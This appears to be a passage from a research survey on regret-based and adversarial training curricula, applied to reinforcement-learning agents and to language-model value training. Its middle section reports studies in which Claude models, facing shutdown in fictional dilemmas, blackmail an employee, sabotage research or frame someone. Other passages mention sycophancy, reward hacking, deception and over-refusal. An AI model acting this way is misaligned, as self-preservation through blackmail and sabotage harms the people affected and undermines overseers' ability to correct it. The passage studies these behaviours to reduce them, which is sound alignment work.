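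A language model can also write the scenarios, which removes the need for a fixed list of features. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model describes a new task for a simulated robot, then writes a program that creates the world and the reward. It works from an archive of tasks the robot has learned or failed to learn. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The robot then trains on the task. If the robot fails, the language model can make the task easier.

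The tasks soon went beyond the archive's three starting examples to include moving platforms, buttons and levers. They were less varied when the researchers removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. Grading was the weak point, because the language model also wrote the code that checked whether the robot had succeeded, and the results matched human participants' judgments only 72.7% of the time. This would be a bigger problem in value training, where the generator would invent conversations for which nobody had yet decided what a good reply looks like. The experiments also trained a separate robot for each task, so they don't show that a wide range of tasks produces one generally capable student.

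Another difficulty is that most random combinations make no sense when everything varies at once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues studied this with ATLAS, which varies both an agent's instructions and the rooms where it carries them out. ATLAS draws instructions and rooms at random, edits promising pairs and selects by estimated regret, without using a language model. Only 2.7% of the random pairs were solvable. A pair could be unsolvable because, for example, the instruction mentioned a door that didn't exist. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while the regret methods gradually filled their buffers with solvable pairs and did far better. When the researchers drew only instructions that mentioned objects in the room, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable, and random training did as well as the regret methods.

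A language model that writes a whole conversation would seldom produce such mismatches, so the second result may be closer to value training. In that case, a model that writes sensible scenarios could provide much of the benefit of a regret filter. In ATLAS, making each new scenario with a single edit to an old one, instead of the usual seven to ten, lowered performance by about 40%. If the same is true of conversations, a generator should change the user's role, tone and topic together instead of one by one.

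*Dreaming in Code*, in which a language model writes levels for a survival game, is the best test of whether variety is enough. The full method gives the language model the student's performance on both the level it is about to vary and the real game. It also spreads the search over several lines of development. It stops varying a level and moves on once the student succeeds at least a quarter of the time on any of that level's variations. A fifth of the training always happens in the real game, so the student doesn't adapt only to invented levels.

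The researchers then had the language model write levels from only a description of the game, without information about the student or earlier levels. The average score fell from 48.6 to 41.1, about the same as for ordinary training without a curriculum, even though the model could still invent as many levels as it liked. When the model could choose a goal for each level but not change the level itself, the score was 42.8. The gains came from building situations around what the student could nearly do. For training an assistant, this favors giving the generator the student's recent failures before it writes the next conversation. These results don't show which new conversations are worth training on, and Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, who developed the method, describe distinguishing useful intermediate levels from distracting ones as an open problem.

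## The case for teaching principles instead of correcting failures

Regret, learnability and open-ended search are ways of choosing the situations a model should practice. Some researchers doubt that practice on well-chosen situations is enough. A model may learn to behave well in a thousand situations known to cause failures and still misbehave in the next one. If it has learned why a behavior is wrong, it might apply that reason in situations that no generator produced.

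The main evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried several ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test cases helped surprisingly little until the training replies explained the values behind them.

### Training on cases like the test

In each of the test's three dilemmas, the model acts on its own and has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, it handles a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee in charge is having an affair. It could use the affair to blackmail the employee. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

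Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. A judge filtered out transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of the rest (30 million tokens). Every transcript showed an assistant turning down a temptation similar to the test's, yet misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

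They then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the replies by generating them with an added instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model before a conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against rules the model found unjust, and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the student trained only on the scenarios and replies. This training reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

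The assistants in both sets behaved well but explained themselves differently. In one reply written without the instruction, the assistant mostly analyzed its goals, then briefly declined to sabotage a rival AI system. In a reply written with the instruction, the assistant recognized that changing some performance data would be falsification, agreed that the performance measure was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels. These explanations were in the visible replies because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. They repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

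### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Even a rate of 1% was not very reassuring, because the training scenarios were so similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt without human approval, since attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold and explains why the operations team and executives should decide. It also asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests ways to speed up approval. In these conversations, the assistant has no tools and isn't the one facing temptation.

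The researchers made the set in five steps:

1. They gave Claude the constitution and a short description of the behavior that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude listed the relevant principles.
2. For each principle, Claude proposed several types of prompt and wrote scenarios to test whether a model believed in the principle.
3. Claude turned each scenario into a system prompt and a user's message, then revised them to sound more natural. Real users seldom introduce themselves by name, for example.
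4. Claude replied, with part of the constitution added to its instructions.
5. A new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this material reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The model trained on advice also did better on the researchers' automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like scenarios.

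The researchers then left out individual steps. When they didn't revise the prompts, misbehavior was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they didn't do the final rewrite of the replies, it was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

| Scenarios | Replies | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | | 22% |
| Like the test | Ordinary replies that behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
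| Like the test | Written with an added instruction about values | 29 million | 3% |
| Like the test | The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice | Written with part of the constitution, not rewritten | About 3 million | 19% |
| Advice | The same, then rewritten to fit the constitution | 3 million | 1% |

Results depended heavily on the replies in both kinds of scenario. Switching from test-like scenarios to advice conversations did not help by itself. An added instruction was enough to produce good training replies in the test-like scenarios, but only the rewritten replies worked in the advice conversations. The advice set was also much smaller, so it is hard to say whether it needed better explanations or just more of them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

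For the assistant under pushback, a similar set might include a junior accountant who asks whether to go along with a manager who keeps insisting on a wrong figure. A good reply would explain that repeating a claim adds no evidence for it, but that the accountant should reconsider if the manager produces a document supporting the figure. This explanation covers accepting a valid correction as well as standing firm, which a set of examples of standing firm would not.

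### Why the model fell back on old habits

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misbehavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have been a side effect of training for other skills. They came to favor the third explanation, that safety training had included almost no practice in using tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

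Pretraining data include a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people, and the dilemmas read like the opening of such a story. When the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the character called Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehavior significantly, although the stories did not focus on blackmail or similar temptations.

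The researchers also tracked misbehavior while a smaller model went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Misbehavior fell during training, even in a model that had received none of the new material. If the training had been rewarding misbehavior, the rate should have risen. But because these were harmlessness environments, the result is weaker evidence about the possible side effects of training for other skills.

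A related hypothesis, the persona selection model, is that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them. If so, training on a few of a character's traits could bring out the rest. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 replies to harmful requests, which a larger model had revised to follow a written constitution. In some versions, all the harmful requests came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. These models still became safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

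They repeated this with four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and subordination to humans. The constitutions that did best after training on all categories didn't always do best after training on only one. A developer who picked a constitution by its results on familiar cases could therefore pick one that carries over less well to new cases.

This experiment also gives some support to targeted training, since correcting one kind of failure helped with others. But all the versions learned from replies revised under a constitution, so the results don't show whether refusals that include an explanation generalize better than those that don't. Declining a harmful request is also similar in every category, so it may generalize more easily than a behavior like honesty under pressure.

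### Teaching written values through documents

If the advice set worked by teaching ethical reasoning, a developer could also try teaching the written values directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude suits this purpose because it gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons behind them.

Before teaching models to act as assistants, Kutasov and colleagues trained them on invented blog posts, articles, podcast transcripts and stories that discussed the constitution or portrayed AI systems following it. They then added a small amount of generic chat training. With a large set of these documents that emphasized positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These models had much less assistant training than Sonnet 4, so the figures aren't comparable with the 22% above. The benefit lasted through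 later reinforcement learning.

Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters handled difficult conversations calmly and set healthy boundaries reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of them were about ordinary conversations with users. The researchers don't know whether these psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

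One risk is that a model learns to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the text. But they answered some questions differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe themselves. The same gap appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, published in May 2026, applies the idea between pretraining and alignment training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the method trains a model to understand the document that sets out its intended behavior, which improves how it generalizes from the alignment training that follows. Training on documents would then complement a curriculum, since a model already taught the principle might learn more from each corrected failure.

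OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports mostly negative results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AI systems choosing badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained on math, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were small. On most conversational tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both matched or beat the copy trained on neither. On agentic tasks, all three had similar average scores.

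OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, and Anthropic's largest sets were of similar size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the contrast with Anthropic's results. But OpenAI's documents described an AI choosing between two actions, while many of Anthropic's discussed the constitution itself. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from later alignment training, this setup would miss most of the benefit. The good documents clearly beat the bad ones on only a few tests, one of which was a blackmail scenario much like Anthropic's.

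Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but these methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports the worry about correcting failures one at a time, but it is also a reason not to assume that training on principles will generalize everywhere.

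### Narrow faults and broad failures

Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the fault is narrow, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. But they considered the blackmail a symptom of a much broader failure, which training on similar dilemmas might hide without fixing. Such training would also make the test less informative, since a low score would no longer be good evidence about behavior in other situations.

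Correcting individual failures works best when the cases a developer can generate closely resemble the cases that will matter. A particular jailbreak looks much the same wherever someone uses it, but a willingness to break rules for the sake of a goal might appear as blackmail in one setting and a falsified log in another. A developer can find out which kind of problem a model has by training on some cases and testing on very different ones.

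Giving in to pushback probably falls between the two. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

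In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, that benchmark was a set of conversations in which a user keeps pushing a false premise. Improving only one benchmark did not generalize. Direct training can therefore correct a disposition across different kinds of test, provided the developer measures it in several ways.

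The hidden benchmarks still measured the failure that the agents were correcting. They show that training against sycophancy can reduce unfamiliar forms of sycophancy, but not that it would make a model less willing to commit blackmail. The training may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although each drop was within the margin of error.

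Broader training coverage can help even when the additions look irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning environments in which users made harmful requests. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Behavior in the three dilemmas improved faster when these environments were mixed in, and the difference was small but significant. This fits the explanation that safety training had a gap. It also supports the case for wide search, because a generator that varied whether tools were present could have made the same change without anyone diagnosing the problem.

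### What the results imply for adaptive curricula

The drop from 22% to 15% is weaker evidence against adversarial curricula than it may seem. The test-like scenarios were a fixed set, not selected for being hard for the student. The filter also made it harder to learn from failures. If the model misbehaved in these scenarios about as often as on the test, it already behaved well in 78% of them, and the judge threw out most of the others. A scenario in which the model always misbehaved would have contributed no transcripts, whereas a generator with accurate regret estimates would have concentrated on it.

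Better replies to the same kind of scenario nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test, so training on test-like cases can work when the replies are good. But these models did worse on the broad audit than the model trained on advice. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models also differed in other ways. A regret generator that could only produce dilemmas of this kind would have found little regret in Sonnet 4.5, and so little left to train on.

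Even a generator that could also produce advice conversations might not select them. An assistant can give good advice about other people's dilemmas and still misbehave in its own, so the advice conversations would have low regret. They could still be the best training material, because regret measures how badly the student does in a scenario, not how much training on that scenario would improve its behavior in others.

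The advice set did not avoid aiming at failures either. Its first step was a description of a known failure, which an audit of Claude 4 had uncovered. The failure determined which principles to teach, and the training then taught them in a different setting. An adversarial generator could supply such failures. A developer would look for what they have in common, write scenarios about the principle in other settings, and have a model rewrite the replies with the written values in view. (A later section considers whether such a model could also help to estimate regret.)

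Two projects have adapted training to the failures they measured. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that finds and corrects safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than non-adaptive methods did, but the tests targeted those failures. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, guided by an audit of ten failures. The best one reached an alignment score of 65% with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model.

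That is a strong result for so little data, but the same audit guided the search and produced the score. A more direct test would train one model on scenarios from a regret generator and another on a fixed set of scenarios, with the same number of tokens and the same rewriting of replies, then compare them on an audit that neither had trained against.

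## What goes wrong with regret curricula in control tasks

A regret generator could lose such a comparison for reasons unrelated to language. In mazes, driving and robot tasks, regret curricula have failed because the generator's own training broke down, because unavoidable regret stopped the student from learning anything else, and because the student learned the wrong probabilities for things it couldn't see. Training is also not guaranteed to converge. Measuring regret more accurately would not fix these problems, which are separate from the biased estimates in Keys and Chests and from estimates that track the success rate.

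### Generators that collapse or leave the student behind

PAIRED, which trains a generator to widen the performance gap between the student and an antagonist, did worse than random sampling in both mazes and driving. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the difficulty of training the generator. The generator gets no reward until it has built a whole maze, and the two agents it is trying to separate keep changing.

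They observed two kinds of breakdown. In mazes, the generator's choices became less random until it produced only a narrow range of designs. This is called entropy collapse, after the usual measure of randomness. Even when the training distribution allowed up to 60 blocks, the generator's mazes became emptier as training went on, and its students did badly on unfamiliar mazes.

On race tracks, the student fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The generator draws a track by choosing 12 points. Early in training, it found tracks that the antagonist drove much better than the student. After about 2 million steps the tracks became far simpler, but the antagonist still did better on them, so the generator kept being rewarded for producing them. After 5 million steps the student couldn't drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks,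 could. Jiang and colleagues had seen the same decline in their replay paper, where PAIRED students ended up unable to drive the game's original, easier tracks.

The regret in this failure is real because a better driver would score higher on a round track, so even a generator with perfect information might keep choosing round tracks. The equilibrium argument depends on the student being able to switch to any better policy, and this student couldn't find one.

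Mediratta and colleagues tried two main repairs. The first gives the generator and both agents a bonus for keeping their choices random. The second trains the student to imitate the antagonist's actions, because the antagonist has already solved the scenario. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student. The table shows average success in 12 unfamiliar kinds of maze after training with 25 blocks.

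| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With the randomness bonus | 45% |
| With one-way imitation | 18% |
| With the bonus and one-way imitation | 59% |
| With the bonus and two-way imitation | 39% |
| Robust replay, for comparison | 64% |

On race tracks, the bonus with two-way imitation worked best and clearly beat robust replay. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best without imitation. A trained generator can therefore be competitive, but the best fix differed between environments, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

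Adding replay helps less. In REPAIRED, a hybrid by Jiang and colleagues, the trained generator proposes scenarios and the agents learn only from those with high regret. This raised the average score on Formula One circuits from 19 to 293, still below the 341 for random tracks. Mediratta and colleagues instead replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gap between the two agents as the score. This version did worse than ordinary ACCEL in mazes and in the walking task, so the gap itself may be a poor guide. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one possible cause. The antagonist can be left with nothing to learn from, which makes its score a bad estimate of what was achievable. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) reports that a method with a more varied buffer of levels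 also reduced the problem on race tracks.

PAIRED's poor results may not hold everywhere. In a benchmark of four-legged robots from *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), PAIRED scored close to the best methods, while robust replay did worse than random training on terrain of mixed difficulty.

In conversations, a trained generator might settle on one kind of user, or on topics where a second assistant used for comparison happens to do better. This is an inference from results on mazes and race tracks, but it is consistent with the narrow tactics of trained attackers described in the earlier section on wide search.

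### Unavoidable regret stops learning elsewhere

Replay methods don't require training a generator, but they too can run into regret that training can't remove. This happens when a student can't tell scenarios apart, for example when someone disputes its guess at an obscure question. Beukman and colleagues show that a regret-based generator can get stuck on scenarios where training can't reduce the remaining regret.

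Their example is a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm. The student can't see which arm has the goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. The best policy for either version scores 1, and a student that chooses each arm half the time averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both. No policy has a lower maximum regret. For instance, a student that always turns left has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right.

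Suppose the generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent can earn at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. Regret in the two T-mazes stays above that even when the student guesses evenly, so the generator alternates between them and stops producing ordinary mazes. The student might then have the smallest possible maximum regret without being able to solve a single ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax guarantee still holds, but it is of little use for training an agent to solve mazes.

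Choosing by learnability would not help in this case, because it also favors scenarios that chance decides.

The repair applies minimax regret repeatedly, to fewer and fewer scenarios. The method, called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), works like this:

1. Train the student and generator as usual until progress levels off.
2. Set aside the scenarios that the generator settled on. Fix the student's behavior in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in them.
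3. Let the generator choose the highest-regret scenarios among the rest, and train the student only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until the generator has used every scenario or, in practice, for a small number of rounds, such as four.

Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, a new round leaves regret unchanged in the scenarios already set aside and never raises the maximum regret among the rest. The final policy therefore keeps the original guarantee. It may not be the best policy for the later scenarios, because the student must act as before wherever a later scenario looks like an earlier one.

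In experiments comparing ReMiDi with robust replay, both methods had access to the exact regret. When the generator could choose T-mazes or ordinary mazes, robust replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes after the first round, and its agents did better on ordinary mazes. In a second test, where the generator could blindfold the agent, robust replay kept the agent blindfolded for almost all of its training, though the agent still solved many of the test mazes.

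The problem is clearest in a guessing game where one of 64 levers is correct and the generator decides whether the agent can see which. Rewards are 1 or −1 when the answer is visible and 10 or −10 when it is hidden. A random guess therefore has an expected regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. When the answer was hidden, both methods' students guessed correctly about one time in 64, the best possible rate. When it was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly, but robust replay's students failed because they had hardly ever trained on such cases.

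Results were similar for four simulated robots learning to walk. The generator could choose walking tasks or a guessing task with large rewards. ReMiDi scored 257, 321, 193 and 344 on the four robots, and robust replay scored −50, −19, 67 and 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, a single policy can do well in every scenario. They also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates have hidden the problem, in which case better estimates would make it more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing whether a sequence of events could have occurred in an earlier scenario. A program can compute this exactly in these small environments, but in conversations it would have to be estimated.

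Conversations contain a lot of hidden information. The same medication question may come from a nurse or from someone planning harm, and no single reply is best for both. A regret generator would probably keep producing that question and produce few that test habits training could fix, such as giving in to pushback. This is an inference, since the experiments involved only simple simulated agents.

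### Curricula that teach the wrong odds

When a student can't see an important fact, it has to act on how likely that fact is to be true. A curriculum changes how often such facts are true in training, so it can teach the student the wrong probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift (*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2022).

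Bayes' rule shows when the bias matters. After a student has experienced some history, the probability of a hidden fact is

P(fact | history) ∝ P(history | fact) · P(fact).

A curriculum changes P(fact), which is how common the fact is overall. If the history is possible under only one version of the facts, the student can be certain of them, and changing P(fact) makes no difference as long as every version still occurs sometimes in training. The bias therefore matters only where the student remains uncertain.

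In the first experiment's game, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always eating the banana therefore earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 90% of training levels, the banana would average 1.0 and the apple 2.7, so the agent would learn to eat the apple.

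Even a perfect regret curriculum would train the wrong policy here. A student that reaches the last room minimizes its maximum regret by eating the banana 10 times out of 13, which keeps its regret at about 2.3 whichever fruit is correct. That policy does not depend on the 70% figure, and it earns about 2.8 on average instead of 3.0.

In practice the loss was much larger. The regret curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct, and robust replay did worse than random sampling, which earned only about 1.0 because its students had trouble getting through the rooms. Jiang and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which was to keep the apple correct in 70% of levels and let the curriculum control only the rooms. This worked well, and students got through more complicated layouts than those trained by either of the other methods.

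This repair, which they call naive grounding, has a cost when the hidden fact affects what happens along the way. Their second experiment added invisible black ice to a driving game. A car on an icy section can't brake or accelerate. Ice covers about 6% of a typical track, so a student that trains at the true odds gets little practice on it. Their alternative, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them:

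1. Choose a track by estimated regret and have the student start driving.
2. At each step, copy the car's exact state into a second simulator. Redraw the ice there using the true odds, updated for what the student has experienced on this drive.
3. Apply the student's action in the second simulator and train the student on the result.
4. Continue the drive on the original track.

So the student gets into unusual situations more often but learns what would usually follow from them. The researchers tested each method on Formula One circuits with different amounts of ice. Higher scores are better.

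| Share of track with ice | Random sampling | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Robust replay had the lowest score in every row, though at the true odds its gap from random sampling could be chance. SAMPLR's advantage at 40% and 60% ice was statistically significant. At the true odds, naive grounding did just as well as SAMPLR and is much simpler.

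Unexpectedly, robust replay gave its students less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues had introduced the problem with the opposite example, a driver who sees too much ice in training and then drives too slowly in good weather. They attribute the reduced ice to the higher rewards available on clear tracks, which leave more reward to miss and so raise estimated regret.

SAMPLR needs the true odds and a simulator that can return to any earlier state. It also assumes that the curriculum never drops a possible situation entirely, but Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret generator can drop one when it stagnates.

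If the problem carries over to conversation, a model trained mostly on hostile users may learn to treat ambiguous questions as attacks. This would be one cause of the over-refusal discussed in a later section. That is also an inference, and the ice experiment shows that a generator could just as easily make hostile users too rare. A developer could adapt naive grounding by fixing the share of hostile users behind each kind of ambiguous message, but would need a reasonable estimate of that share.

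### Training may circle instead of settling

The guarantee for regret curricula applies only at equilibrium, a condition Mead and colleagues still include in 2026. Training can cycle instead of reaching one. Suppose a generator chooses between users who are right and users who are mistaken. The student trains on mistaken users and becomes stubborn, so the generator switches to users who are right. The student then becomes too ready to agree, and the generator switches back. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild version of this with PAIRED in mazes. The generator's reward fell as the student adapted, then rose when the generator found new layouts on which the two agents performed differently.

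In simple games with a table of payoffs, researchers often get around this by averaging all the policies a player has used. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that the average can approach equilibrium even when the latest policy doesn't. Averaging is awkward for a language model because a developer would have to keep many past versions and choose one at random for each conversation. A developer would prefer last-iterate convergence, in which the latest version itself approaches equilibrium. Some algorithms achieve this quickly when each player gets exact feedback about every option, but there are few results for the noisy feedback that training provides.

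One recent result covers a noisy case. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) considers games in which each player has d options and sees what the other chose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from equilibrium at every round t is at most

C · √(d/t) · [log(dt/δ)]^(3/2),

where C is a constant. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, getting within 0.1 of equilibrium takes about 100 rounds per option. That is practical for a game with 50 options. In a curriculum, each possible policy of the student would count as an option, so the number of rounds would be far beyond reach.

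Monette and colleagues offer a guarantee that does apply to neural networks, with the limits described earlier. If yᵢ is the probability that their generator gives to scenario sᵢ, the two sides play

min over π, max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ · Regret(sᵢ, π) + α · H(y) ].

The entropy of the generator's choices is H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ, and α sets the size of the bonus for spreading them out. Without this bonus, the generator would put all its probability on the scenario with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the student could make it switch to another. The bonus makes the generator's best choice of yᵢ proportional to exp(Regret(sᵢ, π)/α). These probabilities change smoothly as the student changes, so the student can improve while the mix of scenarios shifts gradually.

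The drawback is a weaker focus on the worst case. In the maze experiments, the regret version used α = 0.032 and a list of 4,000 mazes. If one maze had a regret 0.2 higher than all the others, the formula would give it about 11% of the training, whereas a pure regret generator would give it all of the training. The weaker focus may be worthwhile, because some training would continue on other mazes if that maze's regret turned out to be unavoidable. Beukman and colleagues agree that a stronger entropy bonus could reduce stagnation, but point out that much of the training would still go to scenarios from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

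The theorem is also a best-iterate result. It guarantees that training will at some point produce a policy that small changes can't improve much, but that policy may not be the final one. Halving the tolerance can require 16 times as many updates. Monette and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence as an open problem.

The practical results only partly support the theory. In mazes, the method with exact regret did much better than the alternatives on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. The theorem doesn't cover that version, because lowering learnability is not the same as raising the score, so the objectives of the student and generator are no longer strictly opposed.

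An assistant in this kind of training might also swing between stubbornness and giving in, and the final version would then depend on when training stopped. This is again an inference, but a developer can easily guard against the problem by saving versions throughout training and choosing among them with a fixed test that includes both mistaken users and users who are right.

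## Can regret be estimated in a conversation?

No program can compute the best possible outcome of a conversation, so a developer has to compare the student with a substitute for the best behavior. Researchers have used the best of the student's own replies, the same model's replies with written values in its context, and other models' replies.

If the judge is accurate, any of these substitutes can underestimate the best achievable score but not overestimate it. A reply that scores 0.9 shows that 0.9 is achievable, though a better reply may exist. A large gap between the student and the substitute is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a small gap may only mean that the substitute is no better than the student.

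### The best of the student's own replies

Ye and colleagues use the student's own replies in eva, their method with a creator and a solver. PAIRED needed a second student to show what was achievable. In eva, one model replies several times and its best reply sets the standard. The main version scores a prompt x by

score(x) = max r(x, yᵢ) − min r(x, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are sampled replies and r is the score from a reward model, a judge trained to predict people's preferences. One round goes as follows:

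1. Sample six replies to each of 10,000 prompts and score them.
2. Draw a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
3. Have a language model rewrite these prompts, for example by adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps or moving to a related topic.
4. Make a new training set with 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.
5. Sample replies to the new prompts and train the student to prefer the best reply to the worst.

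The researchers applied this to Gemma-2-9B after a first round of DPO and tested the model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. One version of GPT-4 compares the model's replies with those of another version of GPT-4.

| Second round of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Score inverted, favoring small gaps | 52.3% |
| Prompts chosen by the variance of their rewards | 54.8% |
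| Prompts chosen by eva's score, without rewriting | 55.3% |
| Prompts chosen uniformly, then rewritten | 57.5% |
| 10,000 new prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8% |
| eva | 60.1% |

Most of the gain came without the regret score. Rewriting uniformly chosen prompts raised the win rate by 5.9 points, and choosing them by score added another 2.6. With 500 requests, a win rate has a sampling error of about two points, and the researchers used a single random seed. Choosing by score also beat uniform choice on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general helpfulness, by 55.4% to 53.4%, so the score probably helps a little.

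Inverting the score lowered the win rate to 5.2 points below that of uniform choice, which is stronger evidence that the score contains useful information. But that information may be about learnability, since DPO, like GRPO, learns little from a prompt whose replies all get similar scores. Ye and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that the model can improve on a task it has not yet mastered.

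Ye and colleagues conclude that variance can't replace the gap, because the two were only weakly correlated. The weak correlation is surprising, since the variance of six numbers always lies between one twelfth and one quarter of their squared range. If both measures come from the same replies, they should rank prompts in a similar order. Until someone repeats the comparison, this result is weak evidence against using variance to measure learnability for graded scores.

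The curriculum also drifted toward mathematics and coding over successive rounds, and the student improved most in coding, math and reasoning. This is a problem for value training, though it may suit a general assistant. A wrong answer to a math problem is likely to score far below a right one, while a candid reply and a slightly flattering one may score almost the same. A generator that samples prompts by the size of this gap would then rarely pick ones that test for flattery. The rewriting instructions, some of which ask for more reasoning steps, may have contributed to the drift. A developer could limit the drift by comparing scores only within a topic, much as a grid search does.

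### Eight replies that all give in

Suppose a user who claims to be a physician disputes a correct answer about a dose, and the assistant gives in every time. Eight sampled replies each score 0.2. Since the best and worst replies score the same, eva's score is zero and the generator doesn't use the conversation. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage because it screens out prompts that are too hard for the model. But like MaxMC and learnability, the score also screens out bad habits that the model shows every time.

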